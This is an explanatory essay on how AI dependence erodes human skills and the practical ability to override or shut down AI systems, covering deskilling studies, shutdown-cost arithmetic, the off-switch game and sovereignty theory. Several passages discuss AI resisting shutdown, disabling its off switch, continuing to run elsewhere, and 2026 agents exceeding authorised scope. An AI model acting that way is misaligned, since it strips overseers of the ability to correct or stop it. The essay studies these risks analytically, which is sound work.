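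The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill that people need to check an AI's work. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing errors is how people learned. They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant:

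| Use of AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

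The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI, which suggests that AI need not prevent learning. But the groups were tiny, and their members chose how to work, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. The trial lasted about an hour and covered one package, whereas learning a profession takes years. It used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more, because people using them do even less of the work themselves.

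In preliminary tests, about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a clearer warning.

Other research from 2026 mostly points the same way. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. They may have been weaker to begin with, although the first round gives some idea of their starting level. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice.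 Yao points out that programmers of both kinds can produce the same work with AI. A company that looks only at output therefore cannot tell which employees could take over from the AI.

The most publicised study provides some of the weakest evidence. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays, some of them with ChatGPT. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt". According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the claim that the effect lingered when people later wrote without ChatGPT comes from a final session with only 18 participants. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment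 on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Weaker brain activity during the task also does not show that people have lost the ability to write, because they have less to think about while ChatGPT writes for them.

*PAUSE* also describes a much larger analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and their performance on later supervised questions showed a lasting decline. Other things changed in schools during those ten years, so this is weaker evidence about causes than a randomised trial, but it comes from real students over a long period.

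### Supervising a machine that is usually right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence should raise doubts. Expecting help from a machine can also make people look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite two early experiments, both outside ordinary medical practice. In one, people moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. In the other, readers of breast scans detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

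A hospital could use the term "human supervision" for arrangements that miss very different numbers of tumours. Suppose that an AI misses 10% of tumours and a doctor working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 2%. If the doctor relaxes because of the AI and misses 40%, but their mistakes are still independent, together they miss 4%, which is still fewer than either would miss alone. If she looks only where the AI points, they miss at least 10%, because she can't catch any tumour the AI overlooks.

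Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer's advice made operators perform worse, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Supervisors who check everything therefore use up much of the time that automation was supposed to save, so a company that wants the savings has a reason to let them check less.

Something similar happened at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. By the main estimate, AI itself accounts for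 a smaller increase, to about 1.5 times the earlier output. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much.

The number of changes, including those by new developers, roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes the company used to produce, 11 had no human review. It now produces about 310 in the same time, and about 99 of them have no human review. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number they didn't review grew about ninefold.

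Automation bias explains little of this. Reviewers were just as likely to look at changes labelled as AI-written as at other changes by the same developer in the same month, and they left about 9% more comments on the AI-labelled ones. The main reason was that reviewers ran out of time. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment doubled.

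He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not unusually likely to need a bug fix soon afterwards. The lost reviews may have caught little that other checks missed. But these measures don't cover faults that appear after months, or code that has become hard to maintain. The company also provided unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers.

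Developers also learn how a system works by reading one another's changes. When they review less, they get less practice and share less knowledge, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, "cognitive debt" can refer to this loss of a team's shared understanding. Some companies accept the loss deliberately. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that humans must not review its code.

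### What pilots show about rare failures

Airline pilots have used automation for decades, and early results were mixed. In flight-simulator research that Bainbridge cites, an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit, but people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. Pilots reported planning less thoroughly with the autopilot on when outside conditions were abnormal, but more thoroughly when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they had time to think. So automation can help people in a crisis as long as it keeps working.

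Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never regained control. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that errors in manual flying had increased, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

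The crash fits Bainbridge's argument closely, because the pilots had to take over suddenly, with confusing instruments, in a situation they had hardly practised. But investigators study the flights that go wrong. Measuring how much skill pilots have lost would also require counting the times the autopilot disconnected and the crew coped. Nor does the regulator's advice show that extra practice restores lost skill. Testing that would require comparing pilots who got the practice with similar pilots who did not. Flying has also become much safer as automation has spread over the decades, so the benefits of automation may have outweighed some loss of skill.

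### When losing a skill does no harm

Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone suffers for it, because calculators are reliable. Perhaps people could lose other skills to reliable machines just as safely. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed professionals from calculation and gave them more time to look for better tax strategies. They also expect low-level programming knowledge, such as exactly how to type a command, to become less important.

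This reply is convincing when failures are rare, obvious and easy to fix. A dead calculator has a blank screen, and a new one costs a few pounds. Even a user who is bad at long division knows roughly what a restaurant bill should come to, so she will notice if the calculator's answer is far too high.

Rare failures become a problem when each one is serious and people must deal with it themselves. The total harm is

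harm per year = failures per year × harm per failure

Suppose better engineering reduces failures from ten a year to one, but the staff get less practice at handling them. If the remaining failure then does three times as much harm as each one did before, the yearly harm still falls by 70%. If it does twenty times as much, the yearly harm doubles. The gain in reliability clearly outweighs the loss of skill for calculators, and probably does for aviation as a whole, despite crashes like Flight 447. It might not for an AI that ran a country's hospitals, because a failure could affect every hospital on the same day.

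Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She made an exception for failures that unfold within seconds. Even a skilled person would act too late to stop these, so skill loss does not reduce human control over them. They need a reliable automatic response, and she thought that people should not build a plant if they could neither provide one nor accept the consequences of failure.

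The comparison with calculators is weakest when people have to check the machine's work. A second calculator can confirm a sum, but when an AI recommends surgery, often the only independent check is someone who understands surgery. If that person learned the job by accepting the AI's recommendations, their approval is a weak check. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the poor results on finding errors are therefore more worrying than a similar gap in remembering commands would be.

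Sometimes a simple, trusted program can check the work instead. Lean verified Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before any human fully understood it. People still had to make sure the program had checked the right theorem, but that is far easier than following the proof. Where such checks exist, people can safely give up skills well beyond arithmetic. They exist for much of mathematics and some software, but no program can prove that an insurer treated a flooded family fairly.

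With superintelligence, lost skill would no longer be the main obstacle to judging an AI's decisions. Even experts with their skills intact could not check those decisions one by one if the AI far exceeded them in their own field. People would still need their skills to carry on without it. The studies of doctors and programmers are therefore better evidence about how hard it would be to stop using a superintelligence than about whether people could supervise one.

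### From individuals to whole societies

The experiments concern individuals and narrow tasks, and even the longest controlled trial was far too short for anyone to lose the skills of a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover far more people, but mostly show what they produce with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper explicitly does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

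Society might not lose a skill even if many individuals do. Most people have never been able to perform a colonoscopy, and society manages because some doctors can. It keeps a skill as long as enough practitioners remain to do the urgent work and teach others. Yao's contests suggest that examinations without AI can identify people who have a skill, even when everyone's everyday work looks the same.

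However, studies of individuals could miss the most serious danger, which is that a whole profession loses its skills. A doctor who is out of practice can now ask a colleague for help, but that does not work if every doctor adopted the same AI in the same year, or if companies have stopped hiring beginners. Experiments on today's doctors also cannot measure the skills of people who never entered the profession.

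Enfeeblement also includes a loss of initiative, but there is much less evidence for this. *PAUSE* describes research by Michael Gerlich in which people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. That study of 666 people found a correlation, which may exist because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a proposed cycle in which delegating work weakens people's ability to do it alone, so they delegate more. If the cycle is real, small losses could build up over many years. Testing this would require following the same people for years and regularly taking their AI away to see what they could still do and whether they wanted it back sooner each time.

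## Why a power to override AI may go unused or fail

People who keep the legal right to switch off an AI might never use it, because switching the AI off would do more damage than the fault they wanted to stop. They might also try to switch it off and find that they no longer can.

### The drift into dependence

The best-known statement of this worry reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in a *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people. It predicts that people would neither hand over power on purpose nor lose it to machines that seized it. Instead they would "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept every decision the machines made. The reasoning has three steps:

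1. As society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more decisions, because the results are better.
2. The decisions that keep society running eventually become too complex for people to make intelligently.
3. People cannot switch the machines off either, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

The passage comes from *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who signed it "FC". Kaczynski was a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that he threatened to intensify the killings unless newspapers printed the manifesto, and that the FBI recommended publication in the hope of identifying him. Joy first read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who names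 its author only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it.

The second and third steps are separate claims. A country can understand its electricity grid well and still be unable to do without it, and a chess player who cannot follow a program's moves can delete the program without harm. The steps also don't fully support the conclusion, because people who cannot switch everything off at once might still correct single decisions, replace one system at a time or withdraw from AI over ten years. Kaczynski's argument works only if these options fail too.

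Joy also describes a conversation about people merging with robots, in which the computer designer Danny Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. If dependence on AI grows the same way, this is not very reassuring, because people who get used to each step have no particular moment at which to object.

Kaczynski also considered the possibility that people would keep control of the machines. He expected that a tiny elite would then control the large systems, so most people might be unable to use even an override that worked perfectly.

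### What an effective override needs

Suppose that a hospital lets an AI system set the drug doses for all its patients. To override the system when it goes wrong, the staff need seven things:

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A sign that something is wrong | Overdoses look like ordinary complications |
| Judgement | Someone who can tell a fault from a good but surprising decision | No doctor has set doses unaided for years |
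| Authority | Someone with the right to stop the system | The night staff must first reach a director who is asleep |
| Physical means | A way to cut the system off | The software runs in another company's data centre |
| Time | Harm that unfolds more slowly than people can act | The pumps deliver a dose within a minute |
| A bearable cost | A fallback, or a loss the hospital can accept | Nobody can work out doses for 600 patients by hand |
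| Compliance | A system that stops when people tell it to | The system keeps running somewhere else |

Formal authority is only one of the seven conditions, and it can be useless if any other is missing. Improving one condition can also weaken another. If the hospital requires two signatures for a shutdown, it prevents rash decisions but delays the shutdown. If it installs more alarms, staff notice more faults but also have to judge more false alarms.

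*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detecting a fault among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. It also describes a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI can do and people's ability to monitor, limit and interrupt it. There is no agreed way to measure either. Even a widening gap would not prove that control had failed, since the existing safeguards might have enough margin. People therefore have to check the conditions for each system separately.

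Most of the evidence on fading skills and hurried reviewers concerns people's ability to notice and judge faults. But staff who have seen a fault, understood it and have a working switch may still not override the system because of the losses that stopping it would cause.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a system has a serious fault, H the harm that stopping it would avoid if the fault is real, and C the cost of stopping. Someone who wants to minimise the expected loss should stop the system when

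p × H > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ H. If H is 1,000, the threshold depends on C as follows:

| Cost of stopping (C) | Stop if the probability of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 300 | 30% |
| 1,200 | Never |

In the last row, even certainty that there is a fault doesn't justify stopping the system, because stopping it would do more harm than the fault. Kaczynski's comparison with suicide describes this case. The middle row is probably more realistic, and it shows that the increasing harm from stopping a system causes problems long before stopping becomes impossible.

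Suppose ten warnings arrive over several years, each with a 20% chance of being right, and each fault that isn't stopped costs 1,000. If stopping costs 10, the operators should stop every time, which costs 100 in total and avoids all the harm. If stopping costs 300, they should ignore every warning, because ten stops would cost 3,000, while ignoring the warnings would lead to two faults on average, costing 2,000. The expected loss has risen from 100 to 2,000, even though the operators responded correctly to each warning. An investigator who later found ten ignored warnings would be wrong to conclude that the operators were reckless. If they made a bad decision, it was earlier, when they let the cost of stopping grow.

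Delay further raises how probable a fault must be to justify stopping. If the fault has done half its harm before anyone can decide, stopping avoids only 500, so a loss of 300 from stopping is justified only if the probability of a fault is above 60%.

The person who decides may also face different costs from everyone else. If a company would pay the whole 300 for a shutdown but bear only a tenth of the harm from a fault, it compares 300 with at most 100. It would never shut the system down voluntarily, even when the chance of a fault was above 30% and the public would want it to.

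The rule is least helpful for catastrophes. If H is a million and C is 300, the threshold is 0.03%, and nobody can estimate the probability of a hidden fault in an advanced AI that precisely. One expert might put it at 0.01% and another at 1%, and they would give opposite advice even if they agreed on everything else. The rule also assumes an immediate choice between stopping and carrying on, but a brief test stop, or a stop in one region, may do little harm and show whether the fault is real.

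### The off-switch game

An override could also fail because the AI doesn't let people stop it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

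*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) is a simple model of the problem. A robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to both of them.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +6 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −8. The human knows which it is.

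| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unchecked | +6 | −8 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +6 | 0 | 3.6 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm, which raises the average by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm. A robot built this way therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

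The result depends on the human knowing something that the robot does not. If she, like the robot, could not tell a good action from a bad one, she would go by the average and always allow the action. Waiting for her decision would then be worth 0.4, the same as acting unchecked. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers the case in which the players do not see everything, which is normal for anyone supervising an AI that knows more than they do.

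Human mistakes also reduce the value of waiting. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In the numerical example, if the human is equally likely to judge good and bad actions correctly, she needs to be right only 53% of the time for waiting to beat acting unchecked. But if 95% of the robot's proposals are good, she has to be right more than 93% of the time. As an AI improves, it gets better results by ignoring its supervisor unless she improves too, which is a problem if supervisors are losing their skills.

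Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value forms a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × P(override)

Here s measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action rises as the action gets better. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's interventions carry information. The second is what it would expect to lose if those interventions were random. The robot therefore has the most reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the human responds sensibly to the stakes.

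The paper finds that an overconfident AI is hard to correct, but one that is too uncertain is ineffective because it has little idea which actions to propose. This tradeoff gets worse when the AI has more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight is harder to build into systems that make complex decisions.

The model covers a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information about its goal. If the robot could learn from other sources, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the theory more general, but nobody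 has shown that companies can train today's AI systems to have the kind of uncertainty the theory requires.

### A willing system that costs too much to stop

In *The Off Switch*, slides for a talk on the same work, Hadfield-Menell lists four obstacles to shutting down an AI. The AI may be expensive to turn off, people may struggle to tell whether a shutdown is necessary, the shutdown may be hard to carry out, and the AI may try to prevent it. The game deals mainly with the last obstacle, and it leaves out the expense by setting the value of switching off at 0.

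The example changes if stopping has a cost. The human still knows whether the action is good or bad, but when she switches the robot off, she now loses whatever the robot was already doing for her:

| Cost of stopping | What she does about a bad action | Value of waiting | Gain over acting unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches the robot off | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | Switches the robot off | 1.6 | 1.2 |
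| 10 | Allows it | 0.4 | 0 |

If switching off a bad action causes a loss of 5, instead of the 8 lost by allowing it, waiting is worth 3.6 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.6. If switching it off causes a loss of 10, she would rather accept the loss of 8. She then allows every action, good or bad, so the switch has no value. The change happens when switching off causes a loss of 8, the same as the bad action.

In the last row the robot is perfectly obedient. It explains what it plans to do, waits for an answer and would switch off at once if she asked. An override requires research that makes AI systems accept correction, but that research doesn't address the other obstacle, that correcting a system may do people more harm than they can accept. But if she could block the one bad action and keep the robot running, the harm from switching it off would hardly matter. The example therefore supports Kaczynski only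 where people must choose between accepting a decision and losing the whole system.

### Dependent societies that did stop

People have shut down important systems before, at national or global scale. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered the roughly 4,500 civilian aircraft flying over the country to land. Ben Sliney, who gave the order, was on his first day as the agency's national operations manager. Controllers cleared the airspace in about two and a half hours, and airlines began flying again two days later.

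This shutdown met nearly all the conditions for an override. The danger was obvious, one official could act without a long debate, and pilots and controllers already knew how to land aircraft. The country could also manage without flights for a few days. Even so, the short shutdown and the fall in demand after the attacks hurt airlines so badly that Congress gave them $5 billion in aid and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

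Regulators were slower to stop the Boeing 737 MAX. A new flight-control system pushed the nose down when a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. FAA staff then estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

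The MAX made up less than 2% of the world's airline jets, and airlines could easily spare it, so general dependence does not explain the delay. Most of the cost fell on Boeing, which eventually lost about $20 billion, and on the airlines that had bought the MAX. The case is closer to that of the company that pays for a shutdown but bears only part of the harm. The FAA had the authority and the means to ground the planes, and its own analysts had noticed the danger, but the agency judged that it could wait. The delay shows that people may not stop in time even when stopping costs little.

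Japan's nuclear shutdown is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a society cannot switch off what it depends on. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, 54 reactors supplied nearly 30% of the country's electricity. By May 2012 none was running. Two reactors later restarted for about a year, but Japan otherwise did without nuclear power until August 2015.

Japan's reactors shut down gradually, as each one closed for regular inspection and local opposition and new safety reviews kept it from reopening. This gave power companies more than a year to bring back old gas and oil plants and arrange fuel imports. The government made large users around Tokyo and in the north-east cut their peak demand by 15% in the summer of 2011. Japan ran its first annual trade deficit in three decades that year, partly because of the fuel imports. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues later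 estimated that higher electricity prices had led people to heat their homes less, causing more than a thousand deaths.

If that estimate is right, stopping may have done Japan more harm than the added safety was worth, and a complete shutdown might have been the wrong choice under the decision rule. Societies therefore do not always keep a system running just because stopping it would bring large losses. Frightened or angry people can accept those losses, so Kaczynski's prediction is less certain than it would be if based on the arithmetic alone. They can also use an override when they shouldn't.

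In all three cases, a substitute did much the same job. Travellers could drive, airlines had other aircraft, and gas plants could generate electricity in place of reactors. If AI ran power stations, hospitals and banks at the same time, people could not so easily find substitutes in an unaffected part of the economy. The shutdowns also followed visible disasters. A fault in an AI that slightly distorted millions of decisions might never cause an obvious accident for investigators to examine.

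These are also cases in which people succeeded in stopping. A fair test would include harmful systems that societies kept using, such as fossil fuels, whose dangers governments have known about for decades. Their use has continued partly because nobody could switch them off quickly without enormous losses. Governments still have some control, because they can replace fossil fuels over time, as Japan replaced its reactors.

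### What unplanned failures reveal about the cost

Unplanned failures give a rough idea of C, because they show what people lose when a system stops. They probably overstate the losses from a planned shutdown of the same length, which people can prepare for.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all those in use. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

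CrowdStrike was able to withdraw its faulty software update in little more than an hour, but its customers took days to recover. The update affected relatively few computers, but the disruption was widespread because some of them ran airline crew schedules and hospital records. Plans for switching off an AI need to include the time it takes to restart the systems that depended on it.

The largest comparable failure of AI services in 2026 was much milder. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all broke down on the morning of 3 September. Such failures are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed its main fault in about half an hour, although errors later returned, and some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours.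 ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* gives a recovery time of two to three hours for all three companies.

The website Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports of a ChatGPT outage, its highest number for the service in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. That figure counts people who complained, so it is weak evidence of how much anyone lost. Many users could presumably postpone their work until the afternoon.

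The harm from a stop would not grow in proportion to its length. A programmer who waits three hours for an AI assistant may lose almost nothing. After three weeks her company would miss deadlines, and after three months it might lose customers. Some of the harm would eventually lessen as people found substitutes and relearned old skills. The September failure is therefore weak evidence of how much harm giving up AI for a year would do, and weaker still for a future economy organised around superintelligence.

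*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) notes that more businesses now use several AI suppliers so that they can switch if one fails, but that switching helps little when several fail together. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also had problems during the outages and blamed the failures of Grok and Claude. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, traced its failure to a computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the partners that use the centre. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error. Publicly available information did not confirm that the failures had a common cause. If competing services share data centres or other equipment, a business with three suppliers may have only one fallback, or none.

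### Whether disempowerment requires extreme AI power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales raises a more fundamental objection to predictions that people will lose control. He distinguishes "power-to", the ability to get things done, from "power-over", the ability to make others do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, but so do the patients who recover. An AI could likewise become very capable without making people less capable.

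Bales then considers three ways people might lose power. AI might dominate them by exercising illegitimate power over them. It might incapacitate them, so that they could no longer obtain food, form relationships or build good lives. Or it might disenfranchise them by taking away their influence over the direction of civilisation. He argues that the most radical versions require extremely powerful AI with vast, open-ended goals. An AI whose only goal was to give good advice about one share purchase in the next minute would have little reason to take over the world.

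Even a power-seeking AI might have no reason to control people by force. A weak system could not do it, and a sufficiently strong one might not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance, though it could still harm people by taking the resources they need. Bales therefore thinks this route to disempowerment depends on a "Goldilocks zone" between weak and strong systems that may not exist. Even within that zone, trade might work better than force, because people could fight back, try to shut the system down or use other AI systems against it. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is speculative, but thinks it would be relatively strong if its assumptions about AI were true.

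This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that people will be powerless just because AI will be very capable. But Bales discusses only takeovers, in which AI seizes power. He sets aside the possibility Kaczynski described, that AI could make the world too complex for people to understand or shape. A dosing system can become too disruptive to switch off even if it has no goals beyond its job.

Dependence could also make a takeover easier. One of the assumptions Bales identifies is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. If the threat of shutdown gives a hostile AI a reason to cooperate, that reason weakens once people depend on it too heavily to shut it down.

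People also cannot assume that AI will stay within the limits they set. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies exceeded the scope their developers had authorised. Going beyond an assigned task is different from resisting a shutdown, and very far from the extreme power Bales has in mind. But it suggests that companies should test whether a system complies before they grow more dependent on it, because a failed test is much easier to act on while people can still do the work themselves.

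In Bales's terms, the drift argument predicts disenfranchisement without incapacitation, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

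## What sovereignty means for people who depend on machines

People who could no longer overrule an AI without ruining themselves would have lost effective control. Whether they would also have lost their sovereignty depends on its definition, which political thinkers have disputed since the sixteenth century. Under some definitions, a people could depend on machines for everything and still be fully sovereign.

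### Final authority and the right to take it back

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty, at its core, as supreme authority within a territory. Authority is a right to command and to be obeyed, so a gunman has power over his hostages but no authority. A police chief has authority, but it is not supreme, because courts and ministers can overrule her.

The French jurist Jean Bodin wrote the first systematic account of sovereignty in 1576, during a civil war between French Catholics and Protestants. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in response to another civil war. Both thought that only a single supreme authority could restore order, and Hobbes imagined people creating it through a contract in which they handed over all their rights. *Sovereignty* (Ford, 1998) reports that thinkers traditionally concluded that such authority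 must be absolute, perpetual and indivisible. Critics have attacked all three conclusions, partly because real states rarely fit them.

Bodin's requirement that sovereign power be perpetual is important for people who delegate decisions to AI. It means that a ruler can lend someone enormous power and remain sovereign, as long as he can take it back. A Roman dictator had absolute power for a fixed term, but Bodin denied that he was sovereign, because his power was on loan. By this standard, a parliament that let an AI run the country's courts, taxes and army would remain sovereign if it still had the right to dismiss the AI.

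Bodin also considered officials who stay on after their term ends. He called an official who stayed by force a tyrant but a true sovereign, and said that one who stayed because people let him was not sovereign at all. An AI that people depend on too much to dismiss fits neither description, because it uses no force and people with no workable alternative do not freely consent to keep it.

Hobbes argued that subjects owe the sovereign obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. If an AI provided all of a country's defence and policing, and the government could no longer direct it, then by Hobbes's reasoning the government would have little claim to obedience, even if no law had changed.

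### Who decides in an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that emergencies reveal who is sovereign. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". By an exception he meant an emergency so severe that the normal rules no longer work. The sovereign decides whether such an emergency exists and what to do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schmitt fervently supported the Nazi regime in the 1930s. People who reject his politics can still apply his test to AI, because whoever overrides an AI that runs essential services is deciding on an exception.

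A government that depends on AI could lose the ability to decide whether there is an emergency, or what to do about one, while keeping the legal power to decide both. Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid, and only a minister has the legal power to suspend the AI in an emergency. If her officials know only what the AI reports about the grid, she will declare an emergency only when the reports describe one. If her engineers can see a fault for themselves but cannot run the grid by hand, she can declare an emergency but has no useful order to give.

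But as a definition of sovereignty, Schmitt's test includes too many people. The aviation official who ordered civilian aircraft over the United States to land on 11 September 2001 decided on an exception, but he was not the country's sovereign. In Bodin's terms, he was using authority that others had lent him and could withdraw. Many constitutions also divide emergency powers. A government might declare an emergency, for example, while parliament has to renew it and a court can end it. Dependence on AI could weaken all three at once, because a court cannot order a return to normal arrangements that no longer exist.

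### Authority that outlasts control

The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty. Some concern authority, some concern control, and one concerns both. Dependence on AI would affect them differently:

| Sense of sovereignty | What it means | What dependence on AI could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Recognised authority within a state, and the ability to regulate what happens there | The ability, while the recognised authority remains |
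| Interdependence | The ability to control what crosses the borders | Control over money and information that AI systems move faster than officials can follow |
| Vattelian (after the jurist Emmerich de Vattel) | Freedom from outside authorities | Nothing, unless an outsider decides how the AI works |
| International legal | Recognition by other states | Probably nothing |

States have often had one kind of sovereignty without another. In the late 1990s Somalia could not regulate its own borders, yet it could still be free from outside authority. During the Cold War, other countries recognised the Eastern European states even though the Soviet Union had deeply penetrated those states' governments. Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, many universally recognised states do not govern effectively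 at home.

A country that had lost control of its AI could therefore keep its flag, elections and ambassadors. These would be poor evidence that people were still in charge, since a country can keep its ceremonies and its recognition by other states for decades after losing control.

The argument that dependence on superintelligence would end people's sovereignty works only if sovereignty includes the ability to exercise supreme authority, as well as the authority itself. Otherwise, people could lose all effective control and still be sovereign. There is good reason to include that ability, because authority protects people only if they can use it. But few states have ever had full control of their affairs, so this definition makes sovereignty a matter of degree, and people who lost some of it to AI might still have more than many past governments had.

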